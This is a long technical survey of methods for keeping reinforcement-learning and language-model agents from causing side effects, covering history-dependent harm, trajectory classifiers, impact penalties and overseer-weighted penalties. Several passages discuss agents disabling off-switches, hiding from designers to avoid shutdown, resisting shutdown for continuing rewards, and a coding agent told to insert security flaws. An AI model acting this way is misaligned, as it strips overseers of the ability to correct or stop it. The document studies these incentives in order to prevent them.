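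### What the comparison doesn't separate

Ranked objectives fail in the table above, but they fail just as badly on Markovian side effects, which they were designed for. Even with perfect penalties, the robot dirtied the rug on about 97% of runs and the car drove fast through puddles on all of them. This is probably because the slack rule divides the slack so thinly among states that no state gets enough for a precaution that needs a lot of it. The two methods therefore differ in both their memory and their use of slack, and the tests don't separate the effects of these differences.

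A constrained MDP with per-action penalties and one overall slack would separate the effect of the controller from the effect of the slack. Its planner would have no controller but could use its slack anywhere. If this planner also avoided the side effects, the improvement would come from the slack.

In box pushing, I'd expect it to succeed.

The mild category covers even a small amount of dirt, so zero tolerance for both categories means the robot may not dirty the rug at all. A penalty for each push over the rug, with a limit of zero, imposes the same requirement without memory. However, the paper's description of the state includes the positions of the robot and the box, whether the robot is pushing, and the type of surface, but not whether the box is wrapped. If the simulations used exactly this state, a planner without a controller couldn't distinguish a wrapped box from a bare one,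 and a fair comparison would require adding that information to the state.

In driving, a single fast pass near a pedestrian makes a trip severe, so avoiding the severe category needs no memory either. Memory could help with the 25% rule for other puddles. A planner without memory could slow down at every puddle, which would also bring side effects to zero but might take longer. The benefit of memory would then be shorter trips, but the tables don't include trip times.

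A more informative test would tolerate mild side effects and forbid severe ones. Moves in these grids slip to a neighbouring cell 10% of the time, so a robot can't know how much of the rug it will dirty. A robot with memory could take a shortcut over the rug and step off only if slips had used up most of the 25% allowance. Comparing its average time with that of a planner without memory would show how much time the controller saves.

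### Why the rival did better elsewhere

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, who invented ranked objectives, report much better results in *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models* (2020), where the method mitigated side effects in three domains. In experiments on similar grids by Saisubramanian and colleagues (2022), penalties also tended to fall as the slack grew.

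One difference is the discount factor, which was 0.95 in 2022 and 0.99 in 2023. The increase made the per-state rule five times stricter, so the slack needed to slow down at one puddle rose from 20 to 100. But even 20 was far more than the slack in the earlier tests.

The two studies also measured different things. The 2022 article reports the average penalty, while Srivastava and colleagues report the share of runs with a side effect. A robot that crosses one rug cell per run instead of four cuts its penalty by three quarters but still dirties the rug on every run. The difference in measures can't be the whole explanation either. A robot that improved in this way would often move from the severe category to the mild one, but ranked objectives left about 95% of box-pushing runs in the severe category.

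Low and colleagues also tested ranked objectives, on tasks modelled on those in the 2022 article, and measured an average penalty of 0.76 in box pushing. The smallest penalty for a side effect is 5, so at most about 15% of those runs can have had one, far below 97%. The method evidently works on some grids and fails on others, and the published settings don't fully explain why. The 2023 tables are good evidence that one overall slack can succeed where the per-state rule fails, but weak evidence about memory.

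### Labels that arrive late

The linear program discounts harm in the same way as it discounts reward. A category that the controller outputs after a delay of t steps counts as only γᵗ of an occurrence. For a non-Markovian side effect, the output always comes at the end of the trip, when the discount is largest. If every trip has the same length, discounting with γ = 0.99 has these effects:

| Delay before the label | Weight of one harmful trip | True probability allowed by a 10% threshold |
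|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 1 | 10% |
| 30 steps | 0.74 | 13.5% |
| 100 steps | 0.37 | 27% |
| 230 steps | 0.10 | 100% |

For trips of about 230 steps or more, a 10% threshold allows the side effect to happen every time. The planner also treats a harmful long trip as less serious than an equally harmful short one, which no user is likely to want.

If the threshold is above zero, a designer who knows the maximum length of a trip can compensate by lowering it. For example, if every label comes within 30 steps, a threshold of 7.4% guarantees a true probability of at most 10%. Another solution is to discount only the reward. Low and colleagues do this because their limit applies directly to the expected share of trajectories in each category.

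### A recurrent classifier

Low and colleagues replace the controller with a recurrent neural network, which reads a trajectory one step at a time and updates a list of numbers that summarises the steps so far. At the end, it outputs Ĉᵢ(τ), the estimated probability that trajectory τ belongs to category i. The network reads states and actions directly, so nobody has to write a labelling function, but it needs far more examples. In the main tests, it learned from nearly 200,000 labelled trajectories per task and reached an accuracy of about 99%.

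The agent then looks for a policy with the highest expected reward J_R that keeps the average of Ĉᵢ at or below a limit dᵢ for each category. It does this with Lagrange multipliers, which are adjustable weights λᵢ on the amounts by which the policy exceeds its limits:

L = J_R − Σ λᵢ (E[Ĉᵢ(τ)] − dᵢ)

The agent changes its policy to increase L, while the program raises λᵢ when category i is more frequent than the limit and lowers it when the category is rarer. The designer therefore doesn't have to decide how much reward one severe trajectory is worth.

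To change the policy, the agent needs to know how each adjustment would affect Ĉᵢ. Low and colleagues try two ways to estimate this. The model-free method runs the policy and uses only the classifier's final output. If a trajectory is too likely to be severe, the agent makes all the actions in it less probable, including the harmless ones. Over many trajectories, the changes to harmless actions tend to cancel out, since clean trajectories contain them too. But the estimates are very noisy, and classifier errors add to the noise.

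The model-based method calculates how the classifier's output would change if the robot had acted slightly differently at a particular step. For this, it needs a model of the environment that it can differentiate. It writes each random next state as

s′ = μ(s,a) + σ(s,a) ξ

where μ is the average next state, σ is the spread, and ξ is random noise drawn separately. With the noise held fixed, the trajectory is a smooth function of the policy, and the program can trace the effect of any action through later states to the classifier's output. Actions that had little to do with the side effect receive little correction.

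This works badly when the classifier's predictions are too close to 0 or 1. The slope of the usual S-shaped output curve is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. At p = 0.9999 the slope is about 2,500 times smaller than at p = 0.5, so the agent gets almost no indication of how to improve. Low and colleagues recommend training the classifier to avoid such extreme outputs, and starting with a multiplier above zero so that the policy doesn't settle in a region where every trajectory is classified as almost certainly bad.

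### What the classifier achieved

The main tests were the dirty-zone and server-room tasks described earlier, and the target was for 95% of trajectories to be free of side effects. An agent that ignored side effects caused them on almost every run. In the dirty-zone task, the model-based method nearly always met the target, while the model-free method never did and also earned less reward. In the server-room task, most runs of the model-based method succeeded, but the model-free method did not settle on an acceptable policy in any training run.

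Low and colleagues also compared their methods with ranked objectives on grids with Markovian side effects. For these tests, they used a simpler classifier that judges one action at a time.

| Method | Reward, box pushing | Penalty, box pushing | Reward, driving | Penalty, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked objectives | −30.4 | 0.8 | −26.6 | 8.2 |
| Multipliers, model-free | −28.3 | 59.0 | −28.1 | 5.1 |
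| Multipliers, model-based | −26.8 | 0.3 | −25.8 | 3.0 |

The model-free method's penalty of 59 in box pushing shows how much the choice of estimate matters. The other differences are less certain. In driving, the penalties' standard deviations, between 6 and 9, are larger than the differences between the methods.

These tests provide little evidence about memory. The policy depends only on the current state, and in the dirty-zone task the robot learned to go around the zone, even though the rule allowed it one step inside. A fixed penalty for every step in the zone might well have produced the same route. The tests show that an agent can learn to satisfy a rule about whole trajectories from labels alone, given enough labels and a good model of its environment.

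### Assigning blame within a trajectory

Low and Kumar remove the need for a model of the environment by having the network divide its judgement among the steps. Their labels are simply "safe" and "unsafe", and a trajectory is unsafe if any part of it is. At step t, the network outputs the probability that the step is safe, given the state sₜ, the action aₜ and a summary hₜ of everything before. The probability that the whole trajectory is safe is the product of these outputs, so its logarithm is a sum:

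log P(safe) = Σ log P(step t is safe | sₜ, hₜ, aₜ)

Twenty steps with a probability of 0.999 each give a product of about 0.98. If one of them has a probability of 0.05 instead, the product drops to about 0.05. The sum of the log-probabilities has the form that ordinary learning methods need, but each term depends on the past through hₜ, as in *TraCeS*.

A single label for a whole trajectory doesn't determine which steps should get low probabilities, because many sets of probabilities have the same product. Low and Kumar therefore add labels for parts of trajectories. If the first 59 steps are safe on their own and the first 60 are not, step 60 must get the low probability. The violation became complete at that step, but an earlier action may have made it hard to avoid. To account for this, the agent trains a second network to predict the sum of the remaining terms. An action that makes a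 later violation likely then gets a poor score even if no violation has occurred yet.

This definition of safety can't represent every non-Markovian side effect. Each term is zero or negative, so the total can never rise. In the test by Srivastava and colleagues, a car whose share of fast driving through puddles exceeds the 25% limit can bring it back down by adding dry cells to its route. Under Low and Kumar's definition, exceeding the limit during part of the trip would make the whole trip unsafe.

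The researchers tested the method on nine simulated control tasks. For each task, they collected about 400,000 trajectories and labelled them with a script. In three tasks, a simulated walker, hopper or cheetah had to keep its average speed over the last 50 steps below a limit. In others, a ball or car could spend no more than 15% of the last 20 steps outside a safe zone. The classifier's accuracy was about 97% to 99%. The goal was for 90% of trajectories to satisfy the true rule throughout, and the paper reports that the full method learned safe policies with good rewards.

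Part of its success comes from aiming for more than 90%. The agent sets a minimum for the average logarithm of the probability of being safe, which is easier to learn from than the average probability itself. By Jensen's inequality, a policy that meets this limit always meets the original one, but the reverse isn't true. Suppose that 95% of trajectories are certainly safe and the other 5% have a predicted probability of 0.01 of being safe. The average probability is about 95%, which would meet the original limit. The average logarithm corresponds to only 79%, so the agent has to become safer. A version that used the original limit missed the target in every task.

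Low and Kumar also trained a version whose policy and value estimates don't receive the summary of the past. Because it uses the same labels and learning method, it is the closest existing substitute for the control experiment missing from the work on controllers. The full method did better in three of the seven main tasks (the walker, the hopper and one car task), but the version without memory did reasonably well in almost all seven.

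Low and Kumar suggest that it learned to associate the current state with a safe or unsafe history. This makes sense for the speed limits, since a walker that is moving fast now has probably been moving fast for a while. The car has no such clue at the second puddle, because its state there is the same whether or not it has just splashed someone.

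## Limiting changes the task did not call for

Rules, penalties and labelled runs all depend on somebody knowing which outcomes are bad. Another group of methods tries to do without that knowledge by discouraging the agent from changing its surroundings more than the task requires, especially in ways it can't undo. A robot would then avoid breaking a vase because nobody could put it back together, even if its designers had never thought about vases.

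Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, justify limiting these changes by the way designers work. Designers write a reward function, see what the agent does and correct the function, often several times. The next correction will fix a factory robot that goes to the wrong place, but it comes too late if the robot has broken expensive equipment. Nobody knows the right objective at the start, but many objectives depend on the same things. Spilt paint, for example, interferes with every objective that needs a clean floor. An agent that stays able to pursue many objectives will therefore probably stay able to pursue the right one.

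Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give such methods a common form. If action a in state s leads to state s′, the agent receives

r(s,a) − β d(s′,b)

where r is the task reward, b is a baseline state, d measures how far s′ is from b, and β sets the weight of the penalty. A penalty is more flexible than a ban. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, and a large enough reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty, while the few seconds that a robot saves by walking through a vase do not.

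### Measuring lost options

One simple measure of change is how hard it would be to return to the baseline. But any irreversible action then brings the full penalty, so a robot that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the other ninety-nine. Krakovna and colleagues instead propose relative reachability, which measures how much harder it has become to reach each possible state:

d(s,b) = (1/|S|) Σ max( R(b,x) − R(s,x), 0 )

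The sum runs over all states x, and |S| is the number of states. R(s,x) is the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps the best policy takes to get from s to x. It is close to 1 for nearby states and is 0 for states the agent can't reach.

Suppose a robot can stand in either of two places in a room with two vases, each intact or broken. That makes eight states. With γ = 1, R is 1 for any state the robot can eventually reach. It can reach all eight while both vases are intact, four after breaking one, and two after breaking both. The penalty is 4/8 = 0.5 for breaking one vase and 6/8 = 0.75 for breaking both.

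Turner and colleagues' method, attainable utility preservation, replaces states with a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Q_i(s,a) is the expected future reward under auxiliary function i if the agent takes action a now and then does whatever is best for i. The penalty compares this with doing nothing, written ∅:

PENALTY(s,a) = Σ | Q_i(s,a) − Q_i(s,∅) |

The agent then receives R(s,a) − λ PENALTY(s,a)/SCALE(s), where λ sets the weight and SCALE(s) is usually the sum of the values Q_i(s,∅).

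For example, one auxiliary function might reward flowers in the vase and another might reward time at a charging point. Suppose each has a value of 10 if the robot does nothing. A step that breaks the vase lowers the flower value to 0 and, by bringing the robot closer to the charger, raises the charger value to 11. The penalty is 10 + 1 = 11 and the scale is 20, so with λ at its default of 0.67, the robot loses 0.67 × 11/20 ≈ 0.37 in reward. If it instead steps around the vase and the charger value falls to 9, it loses only 0.03. In their tests, reaching the goal earns 1, so a short detour is better than breaking the vase.

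The penalty also applies when the robot gets closer to the charger. Turner and colleagues count gains in ability as well as losses so that the penalty covers avoiding shutdown. An agent that hides from designers who want to switch it off keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from hiding.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. They add a reward for the future tasks that the agent could still complete:

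r_aux(s,b) = β D(s) Σ F(i) E[ γ^max(N_i(s), N_i(b)) ]

F(i) is the probability of future task i, and N_i(s) is the number of steps to its goal from state s. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. The baseline b is the state an imaginary reference agent would have reached by doing nothing from the start. Because the formula uses the larger of N_i(s) and N_i(b), the agent earns reward for a future task only if the reference agent could also complete it.

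The reference agent matters when the agent can gain options at someone else's expense. Suppose there are two equally likely future tasks, putting flowers in a vase two steps away and serving a dish of sushi that a customer is about to eat. With γ = 0.9 and no reference agent, leaving everything alone is worth (0.81 + 0)/2 = 0.405 at the end of the current task. If the agent takes the sushi from the customer and keeps it one step away, the value rises to (0.81 + 0.9)/2 = 0.855. The reference agent removes this incentive because it leaves the sushi alone and so can't serve it later. The value is then 0.405 whether or not the agent takes the sushi, and breaking the vase still lowers it to zero.

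### What to compare the world with

The choice of baseline affects the agent's incentives and how much it has to remember.

| Baseline | What the penalty depends on | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | The new state and a fixed record of the start | Interference |
| The state had the agent never acted | The new state and a second state carried forward from the start | Offsetting |
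| The state had the agent skipped only its last step | The current state and action | Delayed effects |

When the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized even for changes it didn't cause. It may therefore try to prevent them, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference. In one of their tests, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty.

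The customer would have eaten the sushi even if the agent had never acted, so the never-acted baseline removes this incentive. But the program then has to compute what the world would look like by now without the agent. The 2020 method does this by moving the reference agent forward one step whenever the real agent acts. The auxiliary reward is Markovian only when the state includes both the real agent's state and the reference agent's, much as the penalty for a second splash was Markovian only once the car's state included a splash count.

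In a deterministic world with a known starting state, a clock would be enough, because the time determines the reference agent's state. This is harder when events are random. Suppose that on 10% of runs, someone walks in and knocks over a vase. The agent should leave that person alone on those runs and avoid breaking the vase on the others, so the comparison has to assume the same random events with and without the agent. According to the 2020 paper, it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator.

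The never-acted baseline also gives the agent a reason to undo its own good work, a behavior researchers call offsetting. In the vase test, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent gets 50 points for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for the rest of the 20-step run. Suppose the deviation subtracts 1 point per step and the agent rescues the vase on step 2. If it then stands still, it loses 18 points and ends with 32. If it puts the vase back on the belt and the vase breaks four steps after the rescue, it loses 4 points and ends with 46.

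Turner and colleagues avoid offsetting by comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent incurs a penalty for the rescue once, when it earns the reward of 50, and putting the vase back would add another penalty. The penalty depends only on the current state and action, so the agent needs no record of the past.

But a one-step comparison can miss delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is intact one step later whether or not the agent acted. When the vase later breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had skipped its latest action, so the agent is never penalized. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, which simulates doing nothing for some time from both the state where the agent acted and the state where it did not, then compares the results.

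Turner and colleagues show how large the error can be. In their example, an agent will be switched off unless it disables the off-switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary function gives 1 for every step the agent stays on. At the first step, disabling the switch appears to gain only 1 over waiting, because an agent that waits can still disable it at the next step. The actual difference between staying on and being off is 1/(1 − γ), or 250 with their γ of 0.996. A rollout captures this difference because it assumes that the waiting agent keeps doing nothing.

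Rollouts can leave an agent with no incentive to prevent a delayed effect of its own action. In the 2020 paper, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With rollouts, the agent receives the penalty for the vase as soon as it opens the door. Once it is outside, the vase would break by default, so the agent has no incentive to close the door. The never-acted baseline does give it an incentive, because the door would have stayed shut and the vase intact. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, add that a rollout of inaction lets an agent jump but not prepare its landing.

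The past matters in the door example because closing the door repairs the agent's own change if the agent opened it, but is interference if someone else left it open. The state may be the same in both cases, and a penalty that depends only on the current state and action would then be the same too. Using a reference agent preserves the difference.

### What the tests found

Turner and colleagues tested variants of their method in five small gridworlds. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a pacing person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and blocking a pallet moving towards a person.

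| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Attainable utility, with rollouts | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Same, without a model for rollouts | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Same, starting-state baseline | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| Same, never-acted baseline | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |
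| Same, losses only | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Relative reachability | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |

These results mostly match the arguments above. Relative reachability fails two tests because the version tested uses the never-acted baseline and counts only losses. Turner and colleagues expect it would pass all five with their choices on both points. They normally used 30 random auxiliary functions, but five were enough in the crate test. This supports their claim that one ability often depends on the same things as another, at least in a small grid where a single crate affects many states.

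Krakovna and colleagues obtained similar results in 2018. With the baseline that skips only the last step, relative reachability and attainable utility both did well in the sushi, vase and box tests. The simple measure of whether the agent can return to the baseline failed the box test with every baseline. Pushing the box in any direction is irreversible, so the agent took the shortest route. Offsetting also depended on the discount. Without discounting, taking the vase off the belt incurs no penalty if only losses are penalized, because the agent can put the vase back. The agent then has nothing to offset.

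These scores are optimistic because, for each penalty and test, the researchers tried eight values of β and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer wants. This shows that a suitable β exists, but a designer who doesn't know the side effects couldn't choose it this way. The 2020 tests used a fairer rule, which set β to the largest value at which the agent still earned the full task reward, or at least 90% of it if the agent used a neural network to estimate the values of future tasks.

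The table gives the average number of interferences or side effects per run. In the last two columns, the agent collects coins in a room with two or three boxes and can push the boxes into places where it can't retrieve them.

| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | One box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
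| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, no baseline, network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, baseline, network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method ran out of memory with three boxes, and the network still left about one side effect per run in that case. Relative reachability has a similar problem because its exact form compares every pair of states. Attainable utility preservation needs only a value function for each auxiliary reward, and Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that it scales to complex environments.

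### Harm made of many small changes

An agent can't lower its total relative reachability penalty by breaking vases one at a time. In the room with two vases and no discounting, the step-by-step penalties are 0.5 and 0.25, which add up to 0.75, the same penalty as comparing the end state with the starting state. Attainable utility preservation adds up changes in the same way. Without discounting, and if the world stays still while the agent does nothing, the unscaled penalties for many small losses of ability add up to about as much as the penalty for one large loss.

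But the penalties don't match a person's tolerance. In a room with many vases, each additional broken vase adds half as much to the relative reachability penalty as the one before, so the seventh adds less than 0.01. A user who forgives one breakage but not three would want the penalty for each additional vase to grow. The measure also can't represent Srivastava and colleagues' 25% limit for dirt on the rug, because that limit is a fact about the user.

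In the two-puddle example, these measures can't penalize the second splash for following the first. The car's state doesn't record the first splash, so attainable utility preservation gives driving fast at the second puddle the same penalty whether or not the first splash happened. A reference agent doesn't help, because its state doesn't record the car's earlier splash either. If the pedestrian dries off and the car loses no options, even a hundred splashes may incur no penalty.

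The future-task reward depends mainly on the state in which the agent leaves the world. Gradual harm can lower this reward if its effects remain in that state and together make some future task harder or impossible. For instance, a driveway is still usable with one box on it, but not with a row of boxes.

### Protecting other agents' goals

The methods so far consider only what the acting agent could do later, which may differ from what other people need. For example, a robot that can climb over boxes loses little by blocking a driveway with them, even if other people need to use it. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* extends the idea to what other agents could do later. It uses classical planning, where each action's outcome is certain and a state is a list of the facts that are true.

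In their basic version, the planner looks for a plan that reaches the goal while changing as few other facts as possible. It treats each fact that the goal doesn't require it to change as an optional goal, worth one point if the fact ends as it began. This counts every change equally, so they then consider which changes would block other agents.

In the example of the truck that leaks oil, animals can't enter the cells it has crossed unless it cleans them. Afterwards, the beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and the raccoon may want to reach a fountain. The truck would have to clean four cells to keep all three goals possible, but it can clean only three. It can therefore preserve two of the goals, either both of the beaver's or the tree for the beaver and the fountain for the raccoon.

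If the animals can't change their routes, the beaver's two goals are the better choice. The raccoon planned a different route to the fountain from the cleaned one, so it may set off and get stuck. If the animals can find new routes, the planner can weigh their goals by probability. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the raccoon comes next and a 20% chance for each of the beaver's goals. Keeping the tree and the fountain then gives an 80% chance that the next animal can reach its goal, compared with 40% for keeping the tree and the wood.

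To find such a plan, the program makes one extra copy of the world for each possible future goal. The truck's actions affect all the copies, and the planner then tries to reach each goal in that goal's copy. Each additional goal requires more computation, but this method detects harm that builds up over many steps that are tolerable on their own. An oily cell does harm only when it closes the last open route. The planner can detect this without a record of the journey because the final state lists all the oily cells.

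Judging a plan only by its final state misses temporary changes, such as when someone leaves the front door open while shopping and locks it on returning. Klassen and McIlraith suggest adding up the distance from the starting state at every step of the plan, which favours shutting the door early. They acknowledge that their main method doesn't cover agents that act at the same time.

*Be Considerate* brings this approach to agents that learn by trial and error. When an action ends the agent's task, the agent receives

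α₁ r₁(s,a,s′) + γ α₂ Σ P(V) V(s′)

where r₁ is its own reward, V is a possible value function for whoever comes next, and P(V) is its probability. The weights α₁ and α₂ set how much the agent cares about itself and others. Before the task ends, it receives only α₁r₁.

The main example is a shared kitchen where every action carries a penalty of 1. Suppose that closing the fridge takes one action, and that leaving it open would make the next cook take 40 extra actions. If the weights α₁ and α₂ are both 1, the agent closes the fridge. Ignoring the discount, the agent would leave the fridge open only if α₂ were less than 1/40 of α₁.

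Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues compared this with an agent that planned as if it would do the next cook's task itself. In a salad test where both agents had the same abilities, the two methods produced the same behavior and neither let the food spoil. In two tests where the agents' abilities differed, considering the other agent's actual abilities sometimes avoided side effects better. In a fourth test, with cookies, both methods helped the next cook. A designer who only wants to prevent harm can replace V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), the value at the start, so that the agent gets no extra reward for raising the value above its starting level.

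Because the value for others counts only at the end, an agent could put off finishing to avoid a bad result. The paper proves that this can't happen with the formula above if there is no discounting, every step has a cost, and some policy is sure to finish. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) develops a related idea from a measure of each person's ability to reach each possible goal. This measure is 1 once the person has reached the goal and 0 if the goal is out of reach.

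### Objections and replies

Lindner and colleagues object that doing nothing is not always safe. For example, an agent driving on a highway would crash if it did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues had already replied in 2020 that the baseline only needs to represent what happens by default, since an agent doesn't cause the default outcome. That reply works for the sushi example but not for the car. As they pointed out in 2018, if the car would crash by default on a winding road, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in it.

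Small actions can also have large, unpredictable consequences. A robot that moves across a room may eventually change the weather, and an agent that predicts well enough to foresee this would be penalized for almost any action. Its designers could lower the penalty until the agent acts, but then it might accept serious harms too. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions, so that random disturbances average out, but they knew of no method that did this.

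The dispute about offsetting is harder to settle. Krakovna and colleagues propose keeping the never-acted baseline and rewarding the agent in every state where its task remains done, such as while the vase is intact. The agent would then lose reward if it put the vase back. Lindner and colleagues reply that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also outweigh other side effects, that many tasks have no clear finished state, and that continuing rewards give the agent a reason to resist shutdown. For tasks with a goal state, they suggest using a causal model to let the agent undo its changes except for the consequences of reaching the goal. This would treat the door and the vase correctly, but it requires someone to supply the causal model.

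Their most basic objection is that the size of a change is a poor indicator of whether it is bad. In their example, an agent runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces more harmless waste. Changing the penalty's weight doesn't help, because it only determines whether the plant runs. The same penalty would discourage an agent from removing carbon dioxide from the air at no cost.

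*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* argues that random changes tend to be bad, which partly justifies penalising all side effects. But an agent's good side effects need not be random, and the paper also says there is no need to avoid an effect that everyone likes. Penalising only losses would permit more improvements, but in the tests above it also led agents to disable their off-switches. Attainable utility preservation could include an auxiliary function for clean water, which would heavily penalise toxic waste. But the designer would then have to know that water matters, which is some of the knowledge the method was supposed to do without.

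Choosing the penalty's weight, λ, is also a problem. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. In their tests, reaching the goal ends the run and reduces all auxiliary values to zero, so the goal is worth 1 − λ and an agent with λ above 1 never finishes. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range may be narrow, so a designer who lowers λ in fixed steps could go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that causes harm.

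### Penalties for language-model agents

Some recent work applies similar ideas to agents built on language models. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) links relative reachability to whether such agents know what their tool calls will change. It also mentions POLAR, a guard that blocks calls that are hard to reverse. Blocking is stricter than a penalty, so the guard needs an exception when the task requires an irreversible action, such as sending an email.

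Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility preservation more directly. They replace the auxiliary value functions with scores q_i from several overseers, which can be smaller language models. The agent picks the action with the highest value of

U(s,a) − λ Σ | q_i(s,a) − q_i(s,a₀) |

where U is the main model's own score and a₀ is a cautious default action. Instead of fixing λ in advance, the program changes it after every step:

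new λ = λ + η(loss − target)

A harmful action raises λ, which makes the agent more cautious, and a harmless action lowers λ. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss eventually falls to the target or below if the default action is always harmless and every other action has some penalty.

They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text games with labels for ethical violations such as stealing and deception. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from 2025, chose the actions, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. The table gives averages for one game over ten runs of 100 steps.

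| Target rate | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

At a target of 15%, the agent committed about 40% fewer violations with no clear loss of reward. At 5%, it lost most of the reward it had gained over always playing safe. In a separate test with a coding agent that was sometimes instructed to insert security flaws, the measured rates also stayed close to the targets.

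The match is closer than the theorem guarantees. If λ had to reach 1 to make the agent safe, the bound after 100 steps, with the settings used, would still allow a rate 11 percentage points above the target. But the method uses more information than the original penalty. The default action is the one with the fewest violations, the overseers check for particular kinds of harm, and the program needs a signal after each step showing whether a violation occurred. Separate calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied the violation counts, so a harm that this model doesn't detect would not raise λ.

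The changing λ also serves as a simple memory. A violation early in the game makes the agent more cautious later, even if the game's state has no record of it. But λ falls after enough harmless steps, and the target limits only the average rate. With a 5% target, an agent could still commit five violations in 100 steps, which is too many for someone who would tolerate only one.

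## Is the dependence on history in the world or in the agent's description of it?

A splash counter, a controller's node and an adjustable penalty weight all give an agent a record of its past. With the right record, a non-Markovian side effect becomes Markovian. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove treated dependence on history as something to remove by adding labels to the state. Srivastava et al. and Low et al. treat it as part of the harm, which an agent should learn from whole trajectories, and both warn against enlarging the state. The choice between these views affects whether a designer tries to improve the state or how trajectories are evaluated.

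### With enough history, everything is Markovian

Over a finite task, any penalty that depends on the recorded trajectory can be made Markovian by letting the state contain the whole history. Let h be the history so far and u(h) its total value to the user. When the next step t happens, the agent receives

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

where h·t is the history with t added. The formula comes from *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, which adds that a bounded agent may be unable to compute such a reward because it needs a complete memory.

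Whether a side effect is non-Markovian therefore depends on the choice of state representation. Srivastava and colleagues describe the car's state representation as Markovian for navigation but non-Markovian for the splashing.

The construction is useless for planning because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length. If a car on a 15-by-15 grid can move in four directions at two speeds, the shortest trip between opposite corners takes 28 moves, and there are 8²⁸, or about 2 × 10²⁵, possible action sequences of that length. Abel and colleagues cite this kind of growth as a reason to doubt that history-based rewards are reasonable for an agent to learn.

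The remaining difference between Markovian and non-Markovian side effects is how much information is needed to predict the harm, beyond the state defined for the primary task. That amount doesn't depend on what the side effect is called. It may be nothing, a single yes-or-no entry, or a table that grows with the length of the trip.

It also matters whether past events leave traces in the world. A dirty rug shows where the box has been, so a camera pointed at the floor would give the robot everything it needs without any memory. In that case the dependence on history is only in the agent's description. A splashed pedestrian, however, walks away and dries off. The user who objects to the third splash is objecting to something about the past that the street no longer shows.

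### Accumulation and missing features

Suppose a person approves of an action in some state and later objects to the same action in the same state. This can happen in two different ways.

Harm can appear to depend on history for two reasons. The first is accumulation: the harm depends on a count or a set of past events, each of which the agent could observe at the time. The third splash differs from the first only in what came before it, so an agent that remembers the first two can tell the third from the first. The second reason is that the agent's description of the world lacks a feature. The robot can't tell rug from floor, so a push that dirties the rug looks the same to it as a push that does nothing, and remembering a thousand earlier pushes doesn't help if they all looked the same too.

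Comparing the records can help distinguish these cases. If two runs have different labels but identical records from beginning to end, no memory of those records can separate them. Either a feature is missing, the harm happens by chance, or the person is inconsistent. If the records differ somewhere earlier, memory may be enough.

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the effect of missing features in 2022. In their main box-pushing experiments, the agent predicted penalties from whether it was pushing the box and what surface was under it. In the reduced version, it knew only whether it was pushing. In driving, it normally used its speed and the presence of puddles and pedestrians, but in the reduced version it had only its speed. The primary task doesn't need the deleted features, so a designer could realistically leave them out. Without the surface feature, pushes that looked the same to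 the agent could bring a penalty at one moment and none at the next. The agent became worse at learning about its side effects and at avoiding them.

For example, suppose that 20 of the 100 pushes in the feedback were over a surface with a penalty of 10. A model that can't distinguish surfaces will predict the average, 2, for every push. The predicted total then depends only on the number of pushes, so the shortest route, which crosses the rug, looks best. The car could avoid the problem by driving slowly everywhere, but a slow move has twice the cost of a fast one, whereas with the full set of features, avoiding side effects typically took less than 15% of the task's cost.

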